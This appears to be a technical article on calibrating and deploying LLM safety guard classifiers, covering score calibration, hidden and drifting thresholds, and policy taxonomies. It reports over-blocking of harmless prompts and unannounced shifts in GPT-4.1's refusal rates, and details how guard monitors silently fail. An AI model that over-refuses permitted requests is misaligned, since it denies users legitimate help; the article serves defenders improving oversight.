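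Liu and colleagues also gave the guards a message that contained only a space. Aegis-Guard-Defensive gave it about a 71% probability of being unsafe, and WildGuard gave it 0.5%. In another test, they kept real prompts but replaced each reply with a space. Llama Guard 3 gave these blank replies an average 62.9% probability of being safe after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. Every reply was the same harmless blank, so the score, which is supposed to measure the reply, also depended on the prompt.

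### Two ways to correct a score

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number $T$ before computing the probability. The evaluator chooses the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled messages. If $T$ is greater than 1, every score moves towards 0.5. Scaling preserves the order of the scores and the verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, but it can change verdicts at other thresholds. If the "unsafe" logit is 3 below the "safe" one, the raw score is 0.047 and the pharmacy lets the message through. With $T=2$, the score becomes 0.18 and the pharmacy blocks it.

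Liu and colleagues fitted $T$ on one small dataset and applied it to the others. On replies, this lowered the average ECE of eight of the nine guards, usually by a few points. Llama Guard's fell from 22.7% to 19.4%. The ninth, MD-Judge, was the best calibrated to begin with, but its ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Contextual calibration needs no labelled messages. The evaluator runs the guard on a blank message, divides each label's probability for the real message by its probability for the blank one, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If a guard is biased towards "unsafe" on a blank message, this corrects for the bias. The method lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards, again by small amounts, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

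In the blank-message test, WildGuard gave the blank only a 0.5% probability of being unsafe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 200 and turns a score of 0.05 into 0.91. This raised WildGuard's ECE from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's dataset, which contains harmless text as well as harmful text. A test on harmful prompts alone would have made the correction look excellent, because ECE fell to 0.1% on HarmBench, where every request is harmful.

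Neither method brought any guard's average below 10%. Both need the probabilities, so a deployer can't use either method if the wrapper returns only "safe" or "unsafe".

### Guards since 2024

Later research has produced better-calibrated guards. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 8.75% for LLaDA-Guard, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the message and measures how well it can restore them, once with the message labelled safe and once with it labelled unsafe. It then compares the two results instead of predicting a verdict word directly.

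Lek and colleagues turn that comparison into a probability by assuming that harmful and harmless messages are equally common, which isn't true of the pharmacy's traffic. If 12.5% of its messages are harmful, and the comparison is otherwise accurate, Elkan's correction changes a score of 0.80 to 0.36. The pharmacy would block the message at either score, but a deployer with a threshold of 0.5 would block it only at 0.80.

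*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guards' scores change when a text is paraphrased, especially in smaller models, and that training guards to be more consistent also improved their calibration. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that calibration training helped a threshold chosen on development data work on new kinds of input.

A useful score is harder to get from a guard model that reasons before it answers, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, because its first word isn't a verdict. A developer could read the probability of the label at the end, but by then the reasoning may already have determined the label.

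Running the reasoning guard several times and counting its verdicts probably wouldn't help much. When Na (2026) had a reasoning guard redo its reasoning in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% on images changed, so most of the counts would be unanimous. Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, instead computes a probability in a single pass, without written reasoning.

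### any-guardrail's risk score

The any-guardrail library puts many of these numbers into one field, `score`. Its *Taxonomy* page refers to a "canonical risk axis", on which higher means riskier. The library uses a different conversion for each type of guard to put its numbers on this axis.

| Guard | Original output | `score` in any-guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | Severity from 0 to 7 in four categories | Largest or mean severity, divided by 7 |
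| OpenAI moderation | A score in each of 13 categories | Largest category score |
| DuoGuard | A probability in each of 12 categories | Largest probability |
| Judges with a rubric | A rating, such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 10 | The rating, rescaled |
| Llama Guard, WildGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard | Words | `None` |

The Azure conversion changes the meaning most. According to the *Azure Content Safety* page, a severity of 2 becomes 2/7, or about 0.29. A score of 0.29 from a guard with calibrated probabilities would mean the content is probably fine, but here it can mean the content is certainly a mild insult. The library keeps the original severity in its list of categories, where developers can recover it.

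The developer can also choose whether the score is based on the largest severity or the mean. If a message has a severity of 6 for self-harm and 0 for hate, sexual content and violence, the largest severity gives a score of 0.86. The mean severity is 1.5, which gives 0.21. Since 1.5 is below the default cutoff of 2, the library reports the message as valid, even though it also marks the self-harm category as triggered. An application that reads only `valid` would let the message through.

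Taking the largest score makes more sense for probabilities, but the result isn't the probability that the message breaks at least one rule. If three categories are independent and each has a calibrated probability of 0.30, the probability of at least one violation is $1-0.7^3$, or about 0.66, while the largest score is 0.30. Categories such as "self-harm" and "self-harm/intent" overlap, so the true probability is usually closer to the maximum than it would be if they were independent. *DuoGuard* calls its maximum "canonical risk", a phrase the library also uses for rescaled ratings.

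The score and the verdict from OpenAI's service can also conflict. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes an image that OpenAI flagged for violence at a score of 0.35. The *OpenAI Moderation* page explains that `valid` is false whenever OpenAI flags the content, whatever the score. any-guardrail would therefore reject this image and report a score of 0.35, but an application with its own cutoff of 0.5 on `score` would accept it.

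A simple linear rule would convert a rubric rating of 4 on a five-point scale to 0.75 and a rating of 8 on a ten-point scale to 0.78. This assumes that each step up the rubric adds the same amount of risk, which the rubric's author may never have intended. The conversion also doesn't make either number a frequency.

The library leaves the score empty for *WildGuard* and *gpt-oss-safeguard* because, according to their pages, there is no calibrated probability to report. This is cautious, and reasonable for a guard that reasons before it answers. But the library does fill in other scores that aren't calibrated probabilities, such as a severity divided by 7. A first-token score from Llama Guard would at least rank messages by the probability the model assigns to a violation. If the library labelled that score as uncalibrated, a deployer could fit a temperature to calibrate it.

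### One field, several meanings over time

A score's meaning can change even when its field name stays the same. OpenAI's earlier documentation, as quoted in the DeepLearning.AI forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, described `category_scores` as raw scores that "should not be interpreted as probabilities". OpenAI announced "calibrated scores" in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), saying that they represented the probability of a policy violation more accurately and would be much more consistent across future models.

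In its current guide, OpenAI more cautiously defines each score as the model's "confidence" that the input contains content in the category. Such content doesn't always violate a policy, since a news report can contain violence without breaking any rule. OpenAI also warns that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so custom policies based on the scores may need recalibrating.

OpenAI has published little that would let a deployer check the calibration. Its 2026 information sheet for the model reports the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) for 13 categories, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. But AUPRC depends only on how well the scores rank harmful items above harmless ones, so it doesn't measure calibration. If OpenAI halved every score, the AUPRC would stay the same, but a pharmacy that blocked messages scoring above 0.1 would miss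 some it used to block.

The any-guardrail page on OpenAI describes the scores as calibrated probabilities, but it also lists the older `text-moderation-latest` among the supported models. A developer can select that model and receive its scores in the same field, under the same description. An auditor who finds a violence score of 0.35 in a log would need to know which model produced it to decide whether it means a 35% chance.

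### What a shared scale can do

There are good reasons to put scores on one scale. Some guards score risk, but *Guarding the Meaning* uses a safety score, where higher scores mean safer messages. A developer who switched from a guard that scores safety to one that scores risk, and forgot to reverse the comparison, would block harmless messages and allow dangerous ones. A common direction prevents that mistake. It also lets one program sort messages by risk and send the riskiest few to a reviewer, using any guard that returns a score. A common direction is also all that researchers need to compare how well guards rank messages.

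Thresholds, however, can lose their meaning when the guard changes. Suppose the pharmacy moves from a calibrated guard to Azure through any-guardrail and keeps its threshold of 0.1 on `score`. A severity of 1 becomes 0.14, so the pharmacy now blocks everything that Azure rates above zero. If Deployer A makes the same move and keeps its threshold of 0.5, it blocks only severities of 4 and above. Both had based their thresholds on how bad a miss is compared with a false block. The new rules have no connection to that comparison, and the program raises no error.

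To give two guards' scores the same meaning, a deployer has to check each guard's scores against labelled messages from its own traffic. The pharmacy could take 200 messages that Azure rated 2 and have a pharmacist decide which broke the pharmacy's policy. If 20 did, a message rated 2 has about a 10% chance of breaking the policy, give or take four percentage points. The pharmacy would have to do the same for the other ratings, and repeat the process whenever the guard, the policy or the traffic changed. The probability should go in a separate field beside Azure's severity rating, because the pharmacy still needs that rating to judge how bad a miss would be.

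## Thresholds that are hidden, inherited or changed without notice

A deployer can choose a sensible threshold by checking a guard's scores against labelled messages, but often somebody else has already chosen it, or the deployer's choice has stopped working without anyone noticing. A hidden threshold is a cutoff the provider applies but does not publish. An inherited threshold is a library's default that the deployer has never reconsidered. A moved threshold has the same value as before, but the model that produces the scores has changed.

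### Hidden thresholds

OpenAI defines the `flagged` field in its moderation results as true if the model "classifies the content as potentially harmful". It does not give the cutoffs for this, but they seem to differ between categories. In OpenAI's sample result for a frame from a war film, graphic violence scores 0.377 and is not flagged. The developer in *Understanding category_scores moderation values* had an image flagged for violence at 0.35. If the same version of the model produced both results, its cutoff is above 0.377 for graphic violence and no higher than 0.35 for violence.

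That developer wanted to allow pictures of weapons and skulls, and asked whether to accept any flagged image that scored under 50%. Without knowing the existing cutoff, nobody can tell how big a change that would be. Another forum member replied that OpenAI probably tunes the cutoffs by hand after training, and suggested that OpenAI return a `flag_threshold` with each result.

A deployer can estimate a hidden cutoff by sending many borderline messages and noting the highest unflagged score and the lowest flagged one. This works only if the flag depends on the score alone, and the estimate may be wrong after the next upgrade.

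A wrapper can add a second threshold on top of the hidden one. In any-guardrail, an OpenAI flag always makes `valid` false. According to the *OpenAI Moderation* page, a category score above the developer's own `threshold` does too. Lowering that threshold makes the check stricter, but raising it can't make the check more lenient than OpenAI's. To allow the image that scored 0.35, the developer would have to ignore `valid` and write a rule based on the category scores.

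### Inherited thresholds

The any-guardrail library also wraps ShieldGemma, a Google guard that judges a prompt against a policy the deployer writes. The *ShieldGemma* page gives a default threshold of 0.5 on the probability of a violation, whatever the policy. Another guard, HarmAug-Guard, has the same default. The *HarmAug-Guard* page attributes this value to the guard's research paper, so someone chose it, but not for any particular deployer's traffic.

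Both pages report how often the guards wrongly reject harmless prompts at these defaults. The two test sets, XSTest and OR-Bench, contain harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Guard, with a threshold of 0.5 | Harmless prompts rejected, XSTest | Harmless prompts rejected, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 10.8% | 13.7% |
| HarmAug-Guard | 3.6% | 28.8% |

ShieldGemma rejects three times as many harmless prompts as HarmAug-Guard on XSTest, but half as many on OR-Bench. A developer who switches guards and keeps the threshold at 0.5 therefore gets a different operating point, and can't tell from the threshold whether the new guard will be stricter.

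The pharmacy needs a threshold of 0.1, but the library would use 0.5 unless the pharmacy changed the setting. Other defaults favour blocking. When a request doesn't name a project, the security vendor Lakera applies a default policy that runs every detector at its highest sensitivity.

### How a threshold moves

Suppose the vendor of the pharmacy's guard retrains it, and the new model gives lower scores to the same 1,000 messages as before.

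| Messages | Harmful | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 150 | 45 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The pharmacy still blocks above 0.1. With the old model, it blocked the lower two rows of the table, with 115 false blocks and 40 misses. With the new model, it blocks only the last row, with 10 false blocks and 85 misses. Its false block rate has fallen from 13.1% to 1.1%, but its miss rate has risen from 32% to 68% and its loss from 475 to 775. Deployer A, whose threshold is 0.5, sees no change, because it still blocks the same 50 messages.

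The new model ranks the messages exactly as the old one did, so its AUPRC is unchanged and the vendor could truthfully report that the guard is as good as before. If the pharmacy knew that it needed a different threshold, it could get its old results back by setting it to 0.05.

Better calibration can cause the same trouble. Fiddler, which sells monitoring and guard software, has a safety model that scores text on 11 dimensions, such as "violent" and "jailbreaking". According to Fiddler's *Guardrails* page, release 26.13 calibrated the scores so that 0.5 became the default cutoff for every dimension. Customers of the older model may have used 0.1, and Fiddler warns that keeping it "will over-block benign content". In the page's sample, a user threatens to wreak havoc on the world, and the highest score is 0.119. A cutoff of 0.1 would block that message, but 0.5 would let it through.

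Fiddler announced the change and gave the new number, so customers who read the page can fix the problem quickly. But if 0.1 is hard-coded in a customer's gateway, they may not know it needs changing.

OpenAI warns more generally that policies based on its scores may need recalibrating. This is fair notice that thresholds may move, but it doesn't specify when deployers should check them.

### The precedent in computer vision

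Developers who used hosted image recognition had this problem years earlier. Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019), in *Losing Confidence in Quality*, repeatedly sent the same images to services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft over 11 months. After a pilot with 30 images, they used sets of 1,650 and 5,000, which they sent about every eight days. They checked whether each image's highest-confidence label had changed.

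Top labels were mostly stable, but one service, which the study does not identify, changed them for 16.19% of the images in the smaller set and 5.85% in the larger. Where a label stayed the same, its confidence score often changed, but typically by less than a millionth, which Cummaudo and colleagues dismissed as noise. The 2019 study is therefore evidence that labels changed without notice, but not that confidence scores changed by more than noise.

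*Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up, reports larger changes in confidence. It compared one service's responses to 6,680 images in November 2018 and March 2019. The responses to 331 images, about 5%, had changed substantially. Across those images, 1,334 labels had appeared, 1,127 had disappeared, and 1,054 confidence scores had changed, by an average of +0.0977. Guards usually return a fixed list of categories, so the changes in confidence scores are the closer parallel. An average shift of that size would matter to a pharmacy with a threshold of 0.1.

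The follow-up also presents a way to detect such changes, using a proxy server between the application and the service:

1. The developer gives the proxy a set of labelled images and some tolerances, such as the largest acceptable change in confidence.
2. The proxy sends the images to the service, stores the responses and issues a token that represents the service's current behaviour.
3. The application attaches this token to every request.
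4. On a schedule, the proxy sends the images again. If the responses have changed by more than the tolerances, it replaces its token.
5. The application's old token no longer matches, so the proxy returns an error, "412 Precondition Failed", with the reason.

The developer can choose a warning or a log entry instead of an error. Without the proxy, the service still returned its usual success code after its behaviour had changed. Developers have to build the proxy and pay for its test requests, and more frequent checks find changes sooner but cost more. Cummaudo and colleagues tested the design on recorded changes, not in a working product.

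### What researchers have found in language services

*RealToxicityPrompts*, a public collection of prompts, included toxicity scores from Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) scored the prompts again with a later version of the API. About 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic, and about 200 moved the other way. Many of the largest drops were in prompts with non-American names or technical terms such as "Bitcoin", so the new scores may well have been better. But results scored with the later version could not be compared directly with the published scores.

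Unannounced changes also seem common among hosted language models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers declined to give details, and one of them, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly. These were general language models, but a company that rents an open-weight guard from a hosting provider faces the same uncertainty.

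In the one study that followed OpenAI's moderation service over time, its flags stayed constant between public updates. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, gave it the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages every week in the summer of 2025. In the same period, they saw unannounced changes in how often GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek refused to repeat the pages. GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one topic, Israel's global image, rose from 20% to 60% in two weeks.

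This is good evidence that not every hosted guard drifts, though it covers only one summer and mostly harmless text. Dai and colleagues tracked flags rather than scores, so they would have missed any change in scores that didn't cross OpenAI's hidden cutoffs. Such a change could still have affected a deployer that applied its own threshold to the scores.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) directly measured how updating a language model changes the effect of a probe's threshold. Probes are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with a newer public version without changing the probe or its threshold.

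In 10 of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probe's AUROC, which is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, fell by only 0.0058. In one comparison, between successive versions of Mistral's 7B instruction-tuned model, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught instead fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while its AUROC hardly changed.

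Most of the increases came from replacing a raw base model with a version trained to follow instructions, a bigger change than a routine upgrade. Three of the nine updates in a second group, mostly between models that already followed instructions, changed the rate by a factor of two or more. Shire and Kim also fed prompts to the models differently in the two groups, so the type of update may not explain the whole gap. Their models had at most nine billion parameters, and a commercial vendor may reset its cutoffs at each release, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often hosted guards shift. Still, the results show that a check on ranking can miss a fifteenfold increase in false blocks.

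### A severity that fell from "high" to "low"

On 28 January 2026, a developer at LG Electronics asked Microsoft for help in a public thread, *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026). Azure's content filter had been blocking certain Korean prompts as "high" severity violence. It had since started rating the same prompts "low" and letting them through, although LG had not changed its filter settings. One prompt asked for the latest IT news and another for news about Yemen.

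The developer asked whether Microsoft had changed the filter's model or its severity scale, whether the change was deliberate, and whether there was a history of configuration changes. "Low" seems a more sensible rating for a question about IT news, and the developer recognised that the filter might have improved. It might also have become too lax, or the change might have been temporary.

The accepted answer, from 4 February, summarises a support case. Microsoft staff tested the prompts, supplied filter settings that blocked them, and answered questions about two default configurations. The customer confirmed that this solved the problem. The answer doesn't say whether the model had changed or whether a change history exists.

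The thread is therefore not evidence that Microsoft changed its model. A looser setting would explain why the prompts passed but not, by itself, why their reported severity fell. A new model could explain both, and a switch between default configurations might too. The customer had the old and new ratings but no model version or record of settings for either, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

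### Pinning the model version

One remedy is to pin the version by requesting a particular dated model instead of the latest one. Cummaudo and colleagues recommended this in 2019, and also recommended that every response include an identifier developers could use to look up the model's details. OpenAI's moderation model has both a dated name, `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`, and an alias, `omni-moderation-latest`, which can point to a different model later. The `model` field in the guide's sample response contains the alias, so a log that stores such a response doesn't record which dated model produced the score.

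A deployer that runs its own guard can keep a copy of the weights, but it also has to pin the prompt template and threshold. With a hosted guard, the deployer relies on the host to do what it promised, and the 34 suspected changes to open-weight models suggest that a familiar model name does not guarantee that the model is unchanged.

Pinning also means giving up improvements. OpenAI reported that its 2024 model scored 42% better than its predecessor on an internal test in 40 languages, so a deployer with Korean or Telugu users would have had good reason to upgrade. A deployer can't pin a hosted model forever, either. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) records that Perspective itself is shutting down.

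A guard's operating point can change when its traffic does, even if the guard itself stays the same. *DriftGuard* (2026) tested a toxicity classifier on comments from different periods. As attacks on people's identities became more common, the classifier became more likely to miss toxic comments. A general measure of change in the traffic still stayed below its alarm level.

### Re-testing after a change

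A deployer can detect a moved threshold by keeping a fixed set of messages and running them through the guard regularly. *RADE* (2026) defines a simple statistic for this, the share of test requests whose outcome differs between two versions:

$$D_{t,t+1}=\Pr\left[g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ gives for request $x$. In the retraining example, $D$ is zero for Deployer A and 0.15 for the pharmacy, because 150 of the pharmacy's 1,000 messages change from "block" to "allow". The comparison identifies the messages that a person should review, though a positive $D$ doesn't mean that the new version is worse. It needs no labels, so even a deployer that sees only flags can make it.

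Messages close to the threshold are the most useful for this test, because a small change in the model can change their verdicts. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models in general. Its method finds prompts on the border between two possible outputs and monitors only those. It performed about as well as methods that need more access to the model, and it cost one-thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the model's output.

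A deployer who knows that a threshold has moved can often reset it using only harmless messages. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and picked a new cutoff that flagged 1% of them. On average, this brought the false positive rate on other harmless prompts back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Any single reset could be further off, because a 1% cutoff depends on only about ten of the prompts. Resetting the threshold also doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. In the comparison with the largest increase, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts after the reset, down from 39.6% before the update.

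Some classifiers may need retraining as well as a new threshold. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that safety classifiers built on a model's embeddings (its numerical representations of text) collapsed when simulated drift reached 1% to 2%. It recommends retraining them with every model update. The real updates in Shire and Kim's study damaged ranking much less, so it makes sense to measure the damage first and retrain only if resetting the threshold fails.

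### Whether deployers can choose better

To set a threshold, a deployer needs scores that the vendor hasn't already turned into decisions. Lakera's *Guard Results API Endpoint* page describes a service that comes close to this by returning a confidence level for each detector, from L1 ("confident") to L5 ("unlikely"), without making a decision. A deployer can run old conversations through it, compare the levels with its own labels and choose a sensitivity for each detector. Lakera advises against using this endpoint to make decisions on live traffic, because it bypasses the deployer's policies and doesn't log the requests as screenings. Lakera suggests running the ordinary endpoint in a mode that detects threats without enforcement, then turning enforcement on from the dashboard.

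Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues (2020), in *Threshy*, present another tool, which helps software developers with little training in statistics choose a threshold. The developer uploads a file of correct labels, predictions and confidence scores, and enters how serious each kind of mistake is. Threshy proposes a threshold for each label, which the developer can adjust and export as a configuration file. In their example, a farm's robot picks tomatoes. Missing a ripe one matters little because the robot returns twice a week, but the farm can't sell an unripe one, so the threshold for "ripe" should be high. Cummaudo and colleagues had not yet tested the tool with practitioners.

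A vendor could reasonably reply that most deployers don't have the data to improve on its cutoff. If the pharmacy tests the guard on 100 harmful messages and it misses 20, the true miss rate is probably between 12% and 28%. To find those 100 messages in ordinary traffic, a pharmacist would have to label about 800 messages if 12.5% are harmful, and about 5,000 if only 2% are. A vendor with many customers can collect far more examples, especially of rare harms. A small business that sets its own threshold from a few dozen messages could easily do worse than the default.

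The vendor doesn't know how bad a missed harmful message would be for the pharmacy, or how many of the pharmacy's messages are harmful. The pharmacy can estimate both, at least roughly. It can also easily collect harmless messages, which are enough to measure false blocks. A deployer with no data may be right to keep the vendor's cutoff, but it would still need to know the cutoff and the model version to notice when either changes.

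## Policy text and harm categories

"Unsafe" means only that the content breaks the rules the guard applied, so a deployer who doesn't know those rules can't interpret the result, even if they know the guard's cutoff and model version. A pharmacy may want its chatbot to explain how much paracetamol an adult can take, while a bank may want its chatbot to refuse the same question. A guard can therefore correctly return "safe" for the pharmacy and "unsafe" for the bank.

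### Learned and supplied policies

Some guards learn their policy in training. OpenAI's moderation model has 13 fixed categories, and a customer can ignore some of them but can't rewrite them. Other guards read the policy each time they run. The any-guardrail library sends the deployer's rules to gpt-oss-safeguard as a system message, the part of a prompt that holds standing instructions, and inserts them into a slot in ShieldGemma's template. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) included both kinds when it compared its own guard with seven open models. Three guard models received the researchers' 14-category policy in the prompt, while Qwen3Guard applied its built-in policy.

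Pinning the model version fixes a learned policy but not a supplied one, which can change whenever somebody edits a file. *OpenGuardrails* lets each request carry its own list of active categories, so a bank can look for fraudulent advice and a creative-writing site can switch off political content. Two "safe" verdicts from the same guard, even a second apart, may therefore rest on different policies.

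Training labels can also contain policy decisions. *Aegis2.0* (2025) presents a dataset for training guards that includes 29,048 examples with human labels. The majority label was "Needs Caution" for 3,840 of them, and the researchers trained a permissive guard that treats all of these as safe. Its users see the same "safe" for a harmless message and for one that most annotators labeled "Needs Caution".

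Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which the deployer can count as either safe or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that counting it as unsafe better matched the stricter policy behind the Aegis benchmark. In *OpenGuardrails*' results for the eight-billion-parameter version, counting it as unsafe raised F1 from 76.0 to 91.4 on Aegis prompts but lowered it from 81.3 to 68.8 on OpenAI's moderation dataset. A wrapper that reduces the three labels to a yes or no therefore sets a policy that the deployer could otherwise choose.

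### How wrappers lose the policy

A verdict's meaning is lost most completely when a library's template replaces the deployer's rules. Suppose a pharmacy doesn't allow its chatbot to give doses for children under two, but its wrapper fills Llama Guard's prompt with Meta's standard hazard list. The guard may then return "safe" for a question about a baby's dose. That verdict is correct under Meta's list, but it doesn't show that the pharmacy's rule was missing from the prompt.

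In NVIDIA's NeMo, the deployer writes Llama Guard's category list, which avoids this problem. But user messages and replies have separate templates, so a pharmacy that updates only the one for user messages will unintentionally run two policies. With ShieldGemma, the deployer writes the rule and the library supplies the question around it. According to the *ShieldGemma* page, a developer can also select a different template, so two deployers with identical rules may send the guard different prompts.

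A wrapper can also add to the policy. According to the *gpt-oss-safeguard* page, any-guardrail appends a short instruction to end the reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The parser needs one of those words, so the addition is reasonable, but the guard then receives more than the pharmacy's policy file. If that file requires a rule number at the end of the reply, the two instructions conflict.

Small additions to a prompt can matter. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) varied the role description given to a Claude Sonnet model that was judging safety. "Seasoned content safety specialist" and "senior AI safety evaluator" mean much the same, but prompts with such differences in wording produced different levels of strictness. This result comes from one model and a different kind of addition, so it doesn't show that any-guardrail's instruction changes verdicts,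 but it is a reason to test the complete prompt and not just the policy file.

The same any-guardrail adapter reports every broken rule under one category, `policy_violation`. Suppose the pharmacy's policy has three rules, and the pharmacy wants to show a helpline for suicidal messages, call a pharmacist for questions about babies' doses, and end the chat when a user abuses staff. A program that reads only `policy_violation` can't tell which response to use. The `explanation` field contains the guard's full reasoning, so a person could usually find the broken rule there, but a program would have to extract it from free text. The ShieldGemma adapter returns neither categories nor an explanation. The pharmacy could run the guard once for each rule, which would take about three times as much compute.

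Naming the broken rule can be much harder than reaching the right verdict. *AdaGuard* (2026) tested models on user-written policies. On its AdaptiveSafety benchmark, GPT-5.2 gave the right verdict in 76.1% of cases but named exactly the right rules in only 52.7%. On DynaBench, the two figures were almost equal, at 83.1% and 82.9%. A wrapper that merges all the rules hides these naming errors, and a deployer who sends violations of different rules to different teams needs to know how common they are.

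Other wrappers keep the codes but drop their definitions. The codes NeMo returns, for example, are defined only in the prompt file. If the pharmacy inserts a new rule at the top of the list and renumbers the rest, O2 becomes O3, and anyone who reads last month's log beside this month's file will look up the wrong rule.

Anyone who compares guards from different vendors has to merge their categories. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 guards on RabakBench, a benchmark of harmful and harmless text in four languages used in Singapore. They mapped "Harassment" to their own category "Insults" and some "Non-Violent Crimes" to "Misconduct", and left out categories with no counterpart, such as intellectual property. They published the mapping, acknowledged that it was imprecise, and mainly reported whether a guard had flagged a text under any mapped category. A company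 that merges categories in a dashboard may not take any of these precautions.

### One insult under three taxonomies

Microsoft gives "I hate you! You are so stupid" as an example of low-severity hate, but other vendors' definitions don't treat it as hate. OpenAI limits its hate category to hate based on characteristics such as race, religion or disability. Hateful content about other groups, "e.g., chess players", falls under harassment, which covers harassing language towards any target. The insult mentions no protected characteristic, so under OpenAI's definitions it is harassment rather than hate.

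Under the taxonomy of Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's guard for images and text, the correct verdict on "You are so stupid" is "safe", because there is no general category for insults. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reproduces the category list, in which harassment appears only under sex-related crimes. Defamation requires verifiably false information that injures someone's reputation, which this insult is not. The hate category concerns people's personal characteristics, such as race or religion.

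| Guard | Definition that decides the case | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Harassing language towards any target | Harassment, but not hate |
| Microsoft Foundry | The sentence is a listed example | Hate, low severity |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | No category covers a plain insult | Safe |

Suppose a company receives 100 abusive messages a week, of which 80 are personal insults like this one and 20 attack a religious group. If each guard applies its own definitions perfectly, a dashboard that counts "hate" will show 20 messages with OpenAI, and 100 with Microsoft if it includes low severities. If the company switches from OpenAI to Microsoft, hate will appear to rise fivefold.

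The company might try to fix this by merging OpenAI's harassment and hate categories into one called "hate". The count would then be 100 with either vendor, but a later switch to Llama Guard would look like an 80% fall. To interpret any of these changes, someone has to compare the definitions, and a log that records only the merged name doesn't show which definitions to compare.

### Built-in policies and other people's rules

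In *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 guards detect violations of rules from specific fields. They collected more than 150 policy documents from eight areas, including social media, finance, law and human resources, and used GPT-4o to help extract over 1,000 rules in more than 400 risk categories. For each rule, they had language models with weak or no safety training write examples that broke it, then had those examples rewritten to comply while staying on topic. The dataset has over 100,000 examples.

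F1 varied widely by field, as a few of the results show. GDPR is the European Union's data protection law.

| Guard | Social media messaging | GDPR | Finance | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 64.4 | 64.6 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 6.0 | 58.5 | 83.5 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 85.0 |
| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

Azure scored zero on finance, but it looks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, so it can miss every question about insider trading without misapplying its own policy. The benchmark score therefore combines how much of a field's rules a guard's policy covers with how well the guard detects what its policy covers. This combined score is the useful one for a bank choosing a guard, but it doesn't show whether Azure would do better with different rules. The test examples are also synthetic, so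 real violations may be easier or harder to catch.

The two Llama Guard rows also show that a newer version can be worse for a particular deployer. Llama Guard 4 did better than Llama Guard 2 on social media messages, but missed nearly all the GDPR violations. Training on a deployer's kind of policy can help, though *UniGuard* found that a gain from 64.78 to 70.26 on one policy benchmark came with almost no gain on two others.

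### Guards that don't follow the supplied rules

A guard that accepts written rules may still base its verdicts largely on what it learned in training. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by deleting from the policy only the rule that an example broke, which changes the correct verdict from "unsafe" to "safe".

Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to apply user-written rules, changed its verdict in only 36%. *DynaGuard* (2025) had reported that the model was the only guard able to handle unseen policies in a test built from formatting instructions. Both results can be true, because a guard may learn to apply new rules without learning to stop applying old ones.

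Li and colleagues also shuffled the order of the rules in GuardSet-X policies, which should not affect the results. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B stayed at about 77%. Li and colleagues were presenting a competing guard. In the deletion test, some examples may also have broken a second rule that they left in place, so a perfect guard might not reach 100%. But this overlap can't explain why DynaGuard did so much worse than a general model on the same test.

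Llama Guard had similar trouble with posts from the social network Bluesky. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues labelled 4,000 posts by hand under Bluesky's categories. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, while the general model Meta made it from had 0.44. Giving Llama Guard the full Bluesky policy didn't close the gap. The annotators found violations in only about 27 of these posts (2.7%), so the exact scores are uncertain, but the gap is large.

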